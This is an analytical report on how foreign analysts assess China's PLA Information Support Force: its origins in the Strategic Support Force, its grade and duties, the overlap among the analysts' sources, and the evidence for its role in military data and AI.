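# Outside assessments of the PLA Information Support Force and its role in military AI

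## The force, its predecessor and the organizations that assess it

The Information Support Force (ISF) is the part of China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), that builds, runs and protects the networks the rest of the military uses to communicate and share data. Xi Jinping founded it on 19 April 2024 at a ceremony in Beijing. Xi leads the Chinese Communist Party and chairs its Central Military Commission (CMC), the body that commands the PLA. Foreign analysts have since been trying to work out what the force does and how well, mostly from Chinese official media.

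On the same day, the CMC abolished the Strategic Support Force (SSF), which Xi had set up in late 2015 to put space, cyber and electronic warfare units under one headquarters. J. Michael Dahm's *A Disturbance in the Force* (2024) estimates that the SSF may have had 200,000 to 250,000 people, or 10 to 12 percent of the active PLA. Its space branch became the Aerospace Force and its cyber branch the Cyberspace Force. Both now answer directly to the CMC, as the ISF does. The official announcement, in Xinhua's *Xi presents flag to PLA's information support force* (2024), gave no reason for ending the SSF, and analysts still disagree about why it was abolished.

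That evening the defense ministry spokesman, Wu Qian, called the outcome a "new system of services and arms" (CGTN, *China calls Information Support Force 'brand-new strategic arm' of PLA*, 2024). The four services are the Army, Navy, Air Force and Rocket Force. The four arms are the three forces above plus the Joint Logistic Support Force, which dates from 2016. In principle, the services train and equip troops, five regional theater commands lead them in war, and the arms provide specialized support across the military.

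### From department to force

Wu described the ISF as "brand-new" and as established "through restructuring" in the same answer, which Sina's *信息支援部队是全新打造的战略性兵种* (2024) printed in Chinese and English. The second description is more accurate. Joel Wuthnow (2024), in *China's New Info Warriors*, traced the force back through three earlier organizations.

Before Xi's reforms, the PLA's central headquarters was the General Staff Department, whose Informatization Department ran the military's communications and command networks. Xi broke up the General Staff in 2015 and 2016, and a new Joint Staff Department under the CMC took over this work through a unit called the Information Support Base ("base" here means a level of command, not necessarily a place). Between 2017 and 2019, a second round of reforms moved the base into the SSF and renamed it the Information Communication Base. Dahm identified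 it as Unit 61001 and located its headquarters in southwest Beijing, with communications brigades around the country to support the theater commands. In April 2024, the CMC dissolved the SSF, raised the base's status and renamed it the Information Support Force.

Some parts of this lineage are better established than others. John Costello and Joe McReynolds, in China Brief's *Planned Obsolescence*, agree on where the units came from but add that the SSF apparently regrouped them as an "Information Technology Force", which was still recruiting at universities in March 2024. The Informatization Department also had a second successor, the Joint Staff's Information and Communications Bureau. Yasuyuki Sugiura (杉浦, 2024), a researcher at the Japanese defense ministry's institute, could not establish in *情報支援部隊の創設に伴う中国人民解放軍の組織改編* whether the ISF had absorbed all, part or none of the bureau. The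 bureau and the base share the same English initials, and Dahm warns readers not to confuse them.

Annette Lee and James Bellacqua of CNA (2024) wrote that the ISF "appears to be an entirely new organization". This is close to Wu's wording and hard to reconcile with the unit-level evidence. The force's leadership and place in the hierarchy were new, but its brigades and cables probably already existed.

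The force's structure is also still changing. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reorganizes Space Information Support and Assurance Mission*, the PLA has been moving space-related information support from the Aerospace Force to the ISF. The move is incomplete, and it is unclear whether the PLA intends to finish it, so any list of the ISF's units is provisional.

### What the higher grade changes

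The PLA gives every organization a grade, which largely determines whom it can direct and whom it has to bargain with. The services and theater commands hold theater grade, which ranks above deputy theater, corps and deputy corps grade. In the SSF, for example, the staff department had the same grade as the space and cyber departments beneath it, and Costello and McReynolds argue in China Brief that this limited the staff's control over them.

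The communications base probably held corps grade, one step below the space and cyber departments, and it reached the CMC only through SSF headquarters. The ISF holds deputy theater grade and reports to the CMC directly. Wuthnow (2025), in *A New Step in China's Military Reform*, expects that a more senior commander can lobby harder for money and authority. Wuthnow also expects that the PLA can develop one standard procedure for lending the four arms' units to a theater command, because all four now share a grade. The SSF had ranked equal to the theaters, which made such coordination harder.

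The ISF's promotion left it one level below the theaters. Wuthnow thinks this limit is useful because it will make it hard for the force to become a power center of its own. The lower grade also means the services outrank the ISF. Going by grade, the ISF can ask the Navy to adopt a common data standard but needs the CMC's backing to require it.

The Information Support Force's promotion from its predecessor's corps grade to deputy theater grade is a well-supported inference, though the PLA did not announce it as a promotion. Xinhua's announcement gave the chain of command but no grade. Brendan Mulvaney, in *The PLA's New Information Support Force*, wrote only that the arms appear to hold deputy theater grade, while Hsieh (謝), in *近期中國大陸軍兵種結構改革之研析*, an article in a Taiwanese defense ministry journal, gives that grade without qualification. The first commander, Bi Yi, was a lieutenant general,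 which is consistent with that grade. The evidence for the predecessor's grade is weaker. Dahm inferred corps grade from the PLA's usual practice with "bases", and Wuthnow called the predecessor "likely a grade lower".

### What Xi told the force to do

In the April speech Xi called the ISF a "key pillar in coordinating the construction and application" of the network information system, the PLA's term for the linked communications, data and command systems on which joint operations depend. The Indian defense institute MP-IDSA lists the system's functions as gathering information, moving large volumes of data, keeping the picture of the battlefield current, analyzing it, speeding up decisions and coordinating the services. The system includes the PLA's shared command software, the Integrated Command Platform. The term "network information system" was already in PLA doctrine. Wuthnow found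 it in the 2015 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook for Chinese officers, and the 2017 revision described joint operations based on such systems as the "basic form of combat".

Two other ideas explain why the PLA cares so much about its networks. Systems destruction warfare is the idea that a side wins by disabling the enemy's linked systems, such as command posts, communications and logistics, while keeping its own working. A military that believes this has to treat its own networks as a likely first target. Intelligentized warfare is the PLA's term for war in which AI, big data and autonomous systems are built into the joint force. It follows "informatized" warfare, in which networks connect units and weapons, and depends on those networks because AI tools need data that has been collected, moved and put into usable form.

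Xinhua's English report of the April speech is abridged. Mulvaney translated a fuller Chinese account, in which the most concrete tasks Xi gave the force were to "smooth information links, integrate information resources, strengthen information protection".

Xi visited the force on 4 December 2024, during its first party congress. Xinhua's English account, *Xi stresses building strong, modernized information support force* (2024), reports that he urged the "leapfrog development" of the network information system and stressed its security. The Chinese text, as printed in Hunan Daily's *努力建设一支强大的现代化信息支援部队 推动我军网络信息体系建设跨越发展* (2024), includes three points that Xinhua's English version omits. Xi said the ISF is "first of all a combat force", told it to press ahead with a "public service platform" for network information, and asked it to combine and make good use of all kinds of data. CGTN's *President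 Xi stresses building strong, modernized information support force* (2024) kept only the second point, as "build public network platforms". "Public" is misleading in English, because in a speech about military networks the word more plausibly means common to all users within the PLA.

The line about data is the closest Xi came to discussing AI on either occasion. Neither Xinhua's April report nor the December text mentions artificial intelligence, so analysts have had to infer the ISF's role in military AI from other material.

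### Who the assessors are

The Department of Defense is the only one of the main assessors that speaks for the US government. The law requires it to publish an annual report to Congress on China's military, which analysts usually call the China Military Power Report. The report rarely cites sources, so readers cannot tell whether a given statement comes from secret intelligence or a Chinese newspaper. The department does seem to have information that is not in the newspapers. Dahm noticed that the 2023 edition used the names Aerospace Force and Cyberspace Force months before Beijing announced the reorganization.

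Two other groups of researchers work inside the department without speaking for it. The Air Force funds the China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), which publishes studies and translations of PLA material. CASI published Mulvaney's article with a notice that the opinions are the author's alone. Wuthnow works at the National Defense University, the department's graduate school, and attached a similar notice to the 2024 essay.

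CNA and RAND are nonprofit research organizations that depend heavily on US government contracts but do not speak for their clients. CNA operates a research center for the Navy, and RAND operates centers for the Air Force, the Army and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. RAND publishes long studies of PLA doctrine, including one by Jeffrey Engstrom in 2018 that did much to bring "system destruction warfare" into English-language debate. CNA publishes a monthly newsletter, *PLA UPDATE* (2024), which summarizes Chinese media coverage of the PLA.

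The remaining three are private. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, publishes policy reports and takes money from foundations, companies and governments. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, studies AI and national security and is funded largely by philanthropic grants. The Jamestown Foundation, a nonprofit that relies on donations and grants, publishes *China Brief*. Dahm's article and the one by Costello and McReynolds appeared there in the same issue, a week after the ceremony. *China Brief* prints outside contributors under their own names, so its articles on the ISF give the contributors' views rather than Jamestown's.

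### What the assessments rest on

The published assessments rely on a few kinds of open material, each with its own weakness, and none draws on an interview with an ISF officer or an internal ISF document. Official statements are authoritative on who commands whom but vague on everything else. Commentary in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, shows what the leadership wants officers to think. News items about individual units, often under five-digit cover numbers, give places and duties but seldom the whole structure. Procurement notices, which CSET has used heavily in its work on military AI, record what a unit wants to buy, which may differ from what it has in operation. Parades show equipment and formations that the PLA has chosen to display. The 2017 parade included an SSF "information operations group" under a major general, and Wuthnow found that references to the group then declined.

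The larger difficulty is overlap. The table sets out the main material that several authors used.

| Author | Chinese material | Other analysts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mulvaney | Government and defense ministry web pages (five of six endnotes) | None |
| Dahm | Xi's speech, Wu's remarks, *PLA Daily* commentary, unit news | Kania and Costello |
| Costello and McReynolds in China Brief | Official and *PLA Daily* articles, recruitment notices | Dahm; Kania and Costello; their own earlier work |
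| Wuthnow, June 2024 | Xi's speech, textbooks, *PLA Daily*, a senior colonel | Dahm; Samuel Bresnick of CSET |
| CNA, August 2024 | *PLA Daily* commentary, 2019 defense white paper, a senior colonel | None named |
| Wuthnow, April 2025 | Xi's speech, *PLA Daily* commentary, a senior colonel | Costello and McReynolds |

The *PLA Daily* commentary of 20 April 2024 argues that "whoever commands information superiority holds the initiative in war", according to the English summary in Global Times, *PLA Information Support Force significant in promoting high-quality development of Chinese military* (2024). Dahm, CNA and Wuthnow all used this commentary to explain why the force exists. But the commentary repeats Xi's speech of the day before, as do Wu's remarks. This is hard to see in English because translators rendered the same phrase of Xi's as a "key pillar", a "key underpinning" and a "key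 support".

Wuthnow's two articles and CNA's article each quote an unnamed PLA senior colonel who complained of incompatible hardware and software and poor information sharing between units, and expected the ISF to ensure "information superiority". The wording is so similar that they are almost certainly quoting the same officer from the same article. All three assessments therefore rest partly on one person's opinion about what the new force would fix.

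The analysts cite each other on the ISF's origins. Costello and McReynolds relied on Dahm's testimony to a US congressional commission for the base's move into the SSF. They and Dahm cite the same page of a 2021 article by Elsa Kania and Costello, so Costello relied on a source that cites his own work. Wuthnow then took his account of the brigades from Dahm and, a year later, his list of the ISF's functions from Costello and McReynolds. Assessments from outside the United States add little independent evidence. Sugiura worked from *PLA Daily* and earlier research, and the Takshashila Institution (2025), an Indian think tank, built its organization chart from the PLA's website and the Pentagon's 2024 report. CSIS's *Force Design for the Twenty-First Century Fight* draws on the Pentagon's 2016 annual report for the SSF's origins.

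The shared account may still be correct, but six analysts agreeing about the ISF may amount to only one or two independent pieces of evidence. The number of reports that repeat a claim is therefore a poor guide to how likely it is to be true.

The unit news and recruitment notices deserve more weight than their modest content suggests, because the PLA published many of them before April 2024 and for purposes other than explaining the new force. They are also inconsistent. One of Dahm's sources is a 2018 profile of a company commander whose unit looks after a cable between Yunnan and Tibet. The profile places the company in "an information communications base", although Dahm had concluded that the PLA's top-level Information Communication Base was in Beijing. Dahm suggested that the phrase might be an informal term for wherever such units are, but did not resolve the conflict.

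## What the assessors say the force is for

Nearly all the assessors agree that the ISF runs the networks the whole PLA shares, and most add that it defends them. Mulvaney, who directs CASI, wrote in April 2024, days after the force was created, that it appeared to be the old communications base, "responsible for PLA communications networks and network defense". Mulvaney added that its roles and capabilities were "still to be determined", perhaps in China as well.

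A week after the ceremony, Dahm wrote that the ISF would likely keep all of the base's duties, and tried to name the systems involved. The force probably has overall responsibility for the Integrated Command Platform, and its units appear to maintain and repair the National Defense Communication Network, which runs on the military's own fiber-optic cables. It may also coordinate cyber defense through the Network Security and Defense Center. Dahm's sources for the cable network and the defense center date from 2018 to 2022, so Dahm is assuming that the new force inherited the old base's work unchanged.

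A year later, Wuthnow found three priorities for the force in Chinese sources: making communications systems compatible across the PLA, speeding up commanders' decisions (partly with AI tools) and protecting information systems from attack. On protection, Wuthnow points to the war in Ukraine. A Chinese defense-industry article argued that Russia had spared Ukraine's civilian communications because its troops needed them too, and that poor communications had forced Russian generals close to the front, where Ukrainians could target them. Wuthnow presents the link between these lessons and the ISF as speculation. Dahm's suggestion that the force may be China's answer to Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the US effort to link American military networks, is also a guess.

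The evidence that the ISF defends the networks is weaker than the evidence that it runs them. *Why China axed the Strategic Support Force and reshuffled the military* (Arthur, 2024) lists network defense only as a possible duty. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Cyberspace Force defends networks against cyberattacks and espionage. Both forces could have a defensive role, with the Cyberspace Force protecting the country's networks and the ISF protecting the military's own. Xi's instruction to the ISF to "strengthen information protection" fits that division, but none of these sources shows how the two forces divide the work.

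### The comparison with American organizations

Wuthnow compares the ISF's work on networks and radio spectrum to that of the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which supplies communications and information technology to American commands and services. The comparison is a good guide to the force's everyday work but covers only part of what the force may do. Wuthnow compares the ISF's network defense role to that of US Cyber Command, although China's offensive cyber missions belong to the Cyberspace Force. Wuthnow also lists weather, navigation and mapping among the ISF's likely functions, and notes that the force would combine work that the US military divides among several organizations.

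Wuthnow credits that list to Costello and McReynolds, but it does not match their article in China Brief. They wrote there that the ISF was responsible for military networks, communications satellites, spectrum management and the security of military communications. They thought the surveying, mapping and navigation stations had probably gone to the Aerospace Force, and they did not mention weather. Wuthnow may have had another of their works in mind.

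Costello and McReynolds instead liken the new forces to US functional combatant commands, which provide a specialized capability worldwide rather than covering a region. Wuthnow calls this a good analogy too, although a combatant command conducts operations and DISA mainly provides a service. Xi's description of the ISF as "first of all a combat force" fits a combatant command better, but the duties these analysts list are mostly those of a service provider, so DISA is the closer match.

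### Why Xi abolished the Strategic Support Force

Official explanations have been general. China's defense ministry presented the change as part of optimizing the PLA's structure, according to CNA's newsletter. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2025 report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China*, attributes the change to a wish to improve "information network warfare capabilities" but gives no source for that motive.

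Costello and McReynolds think the CMC probably never meant the SSF to last. In 2015 the space, cyber and communications units were scattered across departments, with no common structure that could have become an independent force. On this account, the SSF housed them while they matured. Their evidence is mostly problems the CMC did not fix. The SSF's staff could not fully control branches of equal grade, and the SSF never seems to have created mid-level bases where space and cyber units would work together. When the CMC reorganized the SSF between 2017 and 2019, it built up the separate branches and added the communications units as something close to a third branch.

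These facts fit a badly designed permanent organization just as well as a temporary one. Costello and McReynolds cite no document from 2015 that shows a plan to break up the SSF. Their confidence also varies, since they say in one passage only that the SSF's designers allowed for the possibility of a temporary force, and in another that oddities at its creation "indicated that it was intended to be a transitional structure". The weaker claim is easier to defend but explains much less. Jim Fanell, a former intelligence director for the US Pacific Fleet, gave The Washington Times a similar account, attributing the change to the SSF's "maturation and refinement" as technology changed.

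Wuthnow rejects the view that the SSF was meant to be temporary, arguing that the PLA had never before set up a major headquarters on that basis and that Xi spoke at the SSF's founding as though it would last. Neither point is strong. Xi would hardly have announced the SSF's closure at its founding. Wuthnow's own account also involves something unprecedented, because it treats the SSF's end as the only reversal of a Xi-era military reform. A better objection is that the CMC created the Joint Logistic Support Force directly in 2016, so it is unclear why space and cyber units would have needed a parent organization first. Costello and McReynolds partly answer this by pointing to gaps in the cyber and electronic warfare units' command structure that the CMC could not easily have closed in 2015.

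One explanation for the SSF's end is corruption. Its last commander, Ju Qiansheng, disappeared from public view in mid-2023, and Li Shangfu, the defense minister whom Xi removed that October, had also held a senior SSF post. Costello and McReynolds add two embarrassments from 2023: the Chinese balloon that the US Air Force shot down and Microsoft's disclosure of intrusions into American infrastructure. They think these episodes probably hastened the SSF's end and may have prompted it. Mulvaney told Arthur that corruption might have played a part, while Fanell denied that the purges were the cause.

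Wuthnow's reply is mostly convincing. Li's offenses dated from a different job, running the PLA's Equipment Development Department, and the U.S. Department of Defense agrees that they were "probably" the reason for his removal. Ju reappeared and had not faced charges when Wuthnow wrote in April 2025. Wuthnow also points out that the Rocket Force survived serious corruption. That comparison is limited, because Xi could hardly abolish the force that operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, whereas the SSF's branches could work without their headquarters. Still, Xi could have replaced a corrupt commander without restructuring the force, so corruption could explain why he acted in 2024 but not why he chose this structure.

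Dahm considers corruption, bureaucratic infighting and irrelevance, and suspects a combination. The article offers no specific evidence of infighting. Dahm's evidence for irrelevance is a January 2024 report in the Canadian edition of the newspaper *Ming Pao* that the branches worked largely independently of the SSF's staff.

Wuthnow gave a similar explanation a week after the ceremony, telling Arthur that the SSF had become an "unnecessary management layer" that made it harder for Xi to see what the PLA was doing in space and cyberspace. The claim that the layer was unnecessary is well supported, since Dahm, Costello and McReynolds also describe branches that the headquarters failed to bring together. The claim that it made oversight harder for Xi is weaker. Wuthnow's main example is the balloon, and Wuthnow acknowledges speculating that SSF leaders failed to pass on information about it.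 Removing the headquarters also left the CMC with three forces to supervise instead of one. Wuthnow concedes that Xi has little time for this work and that few CMC members have technical expertise.

The analysts therefore disagree more about what the CMC intended in 2015 than about how the SSF worked. There is no direct public evidence of that intention, and the management-layer account is the best supported because it does not depend on what the CMC intended.

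*'Four services and four arms' lifts CCP control over information warfare* (2024), in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, emphasizes party control instead. But the SSF already reported to the CMC, as the article notes, so the reorganization shortened the chain of command and left the CMC at the top. CSIS appears to have published no dedicated assessment of the reorganization, and its study of PLA readiness, *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, November 2026), has no chapter on the ISF.

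### Whether the force collects intelligence

The Pentagon's December 2025 report describes the ISF in two ways that are hard to reconcile. On page 23, the Pentagon wrote that the ISF oversees network information systems and provides communications support to the whole PLA, while the Cyberspace Force is responsible for "technical reconnaissance", which includes intercepting communications and breaking into computer networks. On page 47, in a passage about a war over Taiwan, it wrote that the ISF is "centralizing technical intelligence collection and management" and giving strategic intelligence to the theater commands. The second description would make the ISF a major intelligence organization, rather than one that mostly carries intelligence others collect, as the first implies.

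The wording on page 47 is older than the ISF. In the 2023 edition, which covers events to the end of 2022, the department used almost the same sentence about the SSF. The sentence fit the SSF, which included the units that intercept communications. In the 2024 edition, after the SSF was abolished, the department kept the sentence but changed its subject to "the former SSF", without specifying which successor would do the work. A year later, it changed the subject to the ISF.

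The most likely explanation is a drafting error. The department had to divide one old paragraph about the SSF among three new forces. It gave the line about seizing "information dominance" to the Cyberspace Force and the line about "information and communications support" to the ISF, whose name is similar, without removing the reference to intelligence.

There is some evidence against this. The drafters added new sentences about Xi's speech and about the ISF's cooperation with the other two forces, so they did more than swap names. The department also has secret sources and may know of a transfer that outsiders cannot see. But the 2024 edition's summary of the ISF mentions only networks and communications, and Costello and McReynolds expected the force to stay out of intelligence work. Page 23 is the safer guide, and page 47 alone is poor evidence that the ISF collects intelligence.

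A new edition could settle the matter, but the department does not appear to have released one by early December 2026. It released the 2024 edition on 18 December 2024 and the 2025 edition on 23 December 2025.

### Who provides support from space

In a Jamestown Foundation article written in a personal capacity, Kristin Burke, CASI's senior space researcher, detailed the unfinished transfer of "space information support" from the Aerospace Force to the ISF. The PLA uses this term for getting satellite images, weather data, maps, positions and communications to its troops. By February 2026, most of the groups that do this work had moved to the ISF.

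| Function | Burke's assessment, February 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Radio spectrum and communications links between the ground and satellites | Probably all with the ISF |
| Mapping, surveying and weather (a unit called Base 35) | Move to the ISF incomplete, or shared with the Aerospace Force |
| Time-correction stations for Beidou, China's satellite navigation system | Unclear |
| Tracking and control of satellites and launches | Staying with the Aerospace Force |
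| Links between satellites | Too early to tell |

Of the roles assessors give the force, communications has the most visible evidence. The ISF's column in the September 2025 military parade included trucks that connect troops and theater commands to communications satellites.

Base 35 is the hardest case, and it matters because it does the mapping and weather work on Wuthnow's list. Burke found no clear evidence that its units now belong to the ISF, though such evidence exists for other parts of the force. The ISF and the Aerospace Force both still recruit weather specialists, but the Aerospace Force may want them for its launch sites. Burke also looked at the numbers the PLA uses to disguise unit names. The ISF's numbers start at 32001, and Base 35's is 32020, close to those that researchers associate with the Aerospace Force. This is weak evidence either way. Costello and McReynolds had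 earlier identified 32001 to 32099 as the range for the whole SSF, so a number in that range may show only that a unit came from the SSF.

Burke also sees a sign of the handover in a new civilian university in Jinan, which is to train people for the ISF and the commercial space industry. But the Chinese authorities approved it in 2020, four years before the ISF existed, so the approval is weak evidence of how the PLA has since divided the work.

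Burke's distinction between controlling a satellite and using it helps explain why earlier accounts conflict. Costello and McReynolds expected the ISF to manage communications satellites, but according to the Pentagon's 2025 report, the Aerospace Force is responsible for supporting most Chinese satellites, including the PLA's. Both can be partly right if the Aerospace Force keeps the satellites working and the ISF manages the links that troops use. The Aerospace Force would then have more time to prepare to attack and defend satellites, which Burke sees as one benefit of the change.

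### Propaganda and loyalty

The Strategist's *Public opinion and PLA loyalty* (2024) gives the broadest account of the ISF's mission. It argues that the ISF spreads disinformation abroad, counters foreign disinformation and has a "major mission" of ensuring that the PLA never turns against the Communist Party.

The loyalty claim relies on Xi's speech in April 2024, in which he called for troops to be "absolutely loyal". In Mulvaney's translation, that phrase comes at the end of a list of instructions about party building, discipline and good working habits. The instructions concern the force's own conduct and do not give it the job of policing the rest of the PLA. Mulvaney treats them as a routine reminder of the party's leading role.

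To support its claim about propaganda, The Strategist cites two PLA authors, Sun Jian and Mei Zhifeng, who accuse the United States of using the media to discredit enemy leaders and want China to respond in kind. It also cites an October 2024 speech in which Xi called for a better ability to "guide public opinion". None of the quoted passages assigns propaganda to the ISF, though they are evidence that the PLA and the party care about it. The Strategist also repeats, in nearly the same words, Mulvaney's point that the PLA treats information as a domain of war equal to land, sea, air and space, but Mulvaney drew no conclusion about propaganda from it.

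In 2025 the U.S. Department of Defense listed psychological and influence operations among the duties that the Cyberspace Force "retains", rather than assigning them to the Information Support Force. In the 2024 edition of its report, the department had said it was unknown whether the Cyberspace Force would "continue to maintain the psychological warfare mission under the 311 Base", the unit that directs propaganda at Taiwan. Costello and McReynolds had used the same words in China Brief months earlier, so the department may have taken its doubt from them. It did not explain why it was no longer uncertain in 2025.

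The Pentagon's assignment is therefore less certain than it looks, but this does not support The Strategist's argument. It was unclear whether the Cyberspace Force would keep the 311 Base, and neither the Pentagon nor Costello and McReynolds suggested that the ISF might get it. Dahm doubts that even the SSF led the PLA's psychological operations, having found very little evidence that it controlled any aimed at targets other than Taiwan.

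## Its role in military data and AI

Analysts who see a role for the ISF in military AI differ in what they mean by it. The ISF might carry the data that AI tools need and put it into common formats, run the command software that contains those tools, or develop the AI itself. It could do the first without the other two, much as an internet provider carries traffic for services that other companies design and run.

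A claim about these jobs is documented if an official text or a reported ISF activity directly supports it. It is inferred if an analyst reasoned to it from such facts, and speculative if nothing published ties the ISF specifically to the job.

### Carrying and standardizing the data

There is documented evidence that the ISF carries the PLA's data. Xi told the force to "smooth information links", and its units train to keep those links working. Tye Graham, a retired US Army officer, and P.W. Singer, a writer on military technology, describe ISF exercises in Defense One's *The future of China's new information support force* (February 2025). In some of them, troops repair optical cables during simulated enemy attacks.

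The claim that the ISF standardizes the PLA's data is inferred. Software that compares a radar track with a satellite image needs both to record time and position in the same way, and the PLA has known for years that its data falls short. A 2018 *PLA Daily* article, which Wuthnow cites, called for "unifying data standards, key links, operating rules, and basic information". The article predates the ISF, so it shows that the PLA wanted common standards but not who would set them. In December 2024, Xi asked the ISF to combine all kinds of data, which suggests that the task belongs to the ISF. But neither Wuthnow nor Graham and Singer name a standard that the force has issued.

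In their August 2024 analysis for CNA, Lee and Bellacqua stay close to this first role. They link better information support to "laying the groundwork" for an intelligentized force, but describe no specific AI task for the ISF. Their best evidence is the *PLA Daily* commentary on the force's founding, which referred to Xi's 2022 call for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities and coordinated development of the network information system. The commentary gave the ISF a key supporting role in meeting these goals. This is the closest thing to an official link between the force and military AI, but it is loose because Xi named the two goals together and the network information system was already the ISF's job.

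Graham and Singer go further and expect the ISF to mine large datasets and give commanders "actionable intelligence", including predictions of enemy movements. The force would then analyze data as well as carry it. This claim is speculative because the Chinese commentary they cite for it is about big data in general. They also expect the force to use "intelligent monitoring systems" to predict network failures. That is also a forecast, but a more believable one, because the ISF would need little beyond data from its own network.

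### Running the command software

Whoever runs the Integrated Command Platform would have some say over which AI tools commanders can use. Dahm wrote in April 2024 that the ISF "probably" has overall responsibility for the platform. Ten months later, Graham and Singer wrote that the force's duties "likely include" overseeing the platform, which they said has AI-driven decision-making tools and real-time data analysis. They also think the Network Security and Defense Center likely belongs to the ISF, as Dahm had suggested. Graham and Singer name no source for either point and may be repeating Dahm, so it is best not to count the two publications as independent support.

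"Responsibility" is also vague. It could mean keeping the servers running and the software up to date, or deciding what the software does. Only the second would give the ISF much influence over military AI.

Wuthnow has become less certain that the ISF's work includes AI. In June 2024, Wuthnow wrote that the force "will be tasked with" upgrading command systems to make better use of AI, but cited no Chinese source for that task. In April 2025, Wuthnow wrote that it would be "logical to assume" that this was one purpose of the ISF's system updates. In the later article, Wuthnow explains that Chinese writers use "network information system" to mean faster decisions as well as compatible equipment, and that one of them lists data analysis, trend prediction and the evaluation of combat plans among the benefits. Xi made the ISF a key support for this system, so the ISF's upgrades would presumably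 include such tools.

The inference is reasonable, and the 2025 wording is the one to cite. Its weakness is that the term is broad, since the ISF could coordinate a system without building or running every part of it. Wuthnow also expects the ISF's commander to use the post's higher grade to "push for the broader integration" of AI-assisted decision-making, which suggests that the ISF would have to persuade other organizations.

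In the same article, Wuthnow reports a PLA senior colonel's claim that commanders in previous wars spent 85 percent of their time processing information and only 15 percent considering operations. The colonel argued that these proportions would reverse once the command system had "network integration". Wuthnow's 2024 essay and CNA's analysis omit the figure, so its only source in this debate is Wuthnow's paraphrase. Wuthnow gives no war, survey or date for the claim, and the exact reversal looks more like a way of making a point than a measurement.

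Even if the figure for time saved is right, it has little to do with AI. The colonel attributes the savings to connected networks, and Wuthnow introduces AI in the next sentence. The figure is evidence of what one officer hopes the ISF's networking will achieve.

Graham and Singer make the strongest general claim, writing that Xi, on his December 2024 visit, underscored the ISF's role as "a driver of innovation and integrator of cutting-edge technologies such as artificial intelligence". The published Chinese text of Xi's remarks does not mention AI, and Graham and Singer seem to have read AI into the passages on networks and data. They say only that the ISF "may" have to integrate drones and autonomous vehicles.

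A month later, Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025) tied the ISF to the Intelligent Precision Strike System, which sends out drones, tracks targets and draws up strike plans. According to a video from its maker, the state-owned arms company Norinco, the system does almost everything autonomously except give the command to fire. The article states as fact that the system is "one of the ways" the ISF is building its network, though it identifies no contract, ISF unit or official to support this. The PLA used the system in an exercise, but any of the services might have been the user, so the link to the ISF is speculative.

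There is firmer evidence that the PLA wants AI in its command software, whoever runs it. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives reported on Chinese procurement records. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a ChinaTechNews summary of their report, the PLA had sought servers able to run the Chinese language models DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system, and had explored using such models on isolated internal networks. The summary does not identify the command system or the unit that wanted the servers.

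### The Pentagon on AI and Multi-Domain Precision Warfare

The US Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (December 2025, p. 19) describes Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, which it calls the PLA's "core operational concept" for a possible war with the United States. The PLA would link its sensors, communications and command systems into one network and put joint forces under a centralized command. It would then look for weak points in the US military's system and attack them with forces from every domain. The PLA would use big data and AI because its commanders would have to process far more information than their staffs could handle in time.

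PLA writers began discussing the concept in 2021. It sits between the military strategic guidelines, which are too general to carry out directly, and joint doctrine, which regulates operations and training. The Pentagon describes what the concept "would" do, and expects the PLA to test and improve the narrower concepts beneath it through simulations, war games and exercises. The concept is therefore much stronger evidence of what the PLA wants its networks to make possible than of what they can do now.

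The report's other main passages on AI are on page 62 and from page 68 onward. The Department of War wrote that the PLA was still developing its theory and doctrine for intelligentized warfare while continuing to invest in AI for unmanned systems, intelligence analysis, decision-making assistance, cyber operations and information campaigns. It judged that large language models could answer questions for military decision-makers and help write code for cyber operations. But it wrote that the unmanned systems China advertised as using AI generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, pilot them remotely or give them extensive inputs. It called the AI features of several systems at the 2024 Zhuhai Airshow, where Norinco showed its strike system, either aspirational or modest.

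None of these AI passages names the ISF. The force appears on pages 21, 23, 45 and 47, which cover the 2024 reorganization, networks and a war over Taiwan. The Pentagon therefore cannot be cited as saying that the ISF has an AI role. But the omission is not evidence against one either, because the AI passages refer to the PLA as a whole, industry and Chinese researchers, without assigning the work to any PLA service or arm.

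According to page 19, Multi-Domain Precision Warfare depends on an integrated network, and according to page 23, the ISF oversees the PLA's network information systems. The ISF would therefore probably carry much of the data that the concept needs. This inference about the ISF's data role is sound, but the department did not draw it, and it does not show who builds the AI.

### Who develops and buys the AI

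Before 2024, there was a stronger case for calling the ISF's parent organization, the Strategic Support Force (SSF), an AI force. In Brookings' *The PLA's Strategic Support Force and AI Innovation*, published in late 2022, Gerald Epstein and Amy Nelson reported that the SSF was responsible for more AI-related equipment contracts than any PLA service. They also counted 12 major military uses of AI that China was developing and judged at least five to be integral to the SSF's mission: intelligent satellites, surveillance and reconnaissance software, automated cyberattack software, electronic warfare software and possibly autonomous vehicles.

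Even so, they did not expect the SSF to be central to the PLA's AI development. They thought other organizations, such as the National University of Defense Technology and the Academy of Military Science, were probably developing the AI for decision support. The SSF would supply information to those systems and use AI in its own work.

It would be a mistake to attribute the SSF's record to the ISF, because at least three of the five uses on Epstein and Nelson's list went to the Aerospace Force and the Cyberspace Force. The division of labor Epstein and Nelson describe may have held up better than their contract ranking, since the ISF's communications work would have it support AI systems that others develop.

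More recent reporting also places the developers of military AI outside the Information Support Force. Defense One describes a language-model system for command networks from a laboratory at the People's Armed Police Engineering University, and planning and intelligence tools from a small company called U-Tenet. In August 2026, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's summary of a Bloomberg report, scholars at the National University of Defense Technology and a PLA engineering university proposed ways for commanders and machines to share decisions. Such proposals don't show that a system has been built, but these are the kinds of institution that Epstein and Nelson meant.

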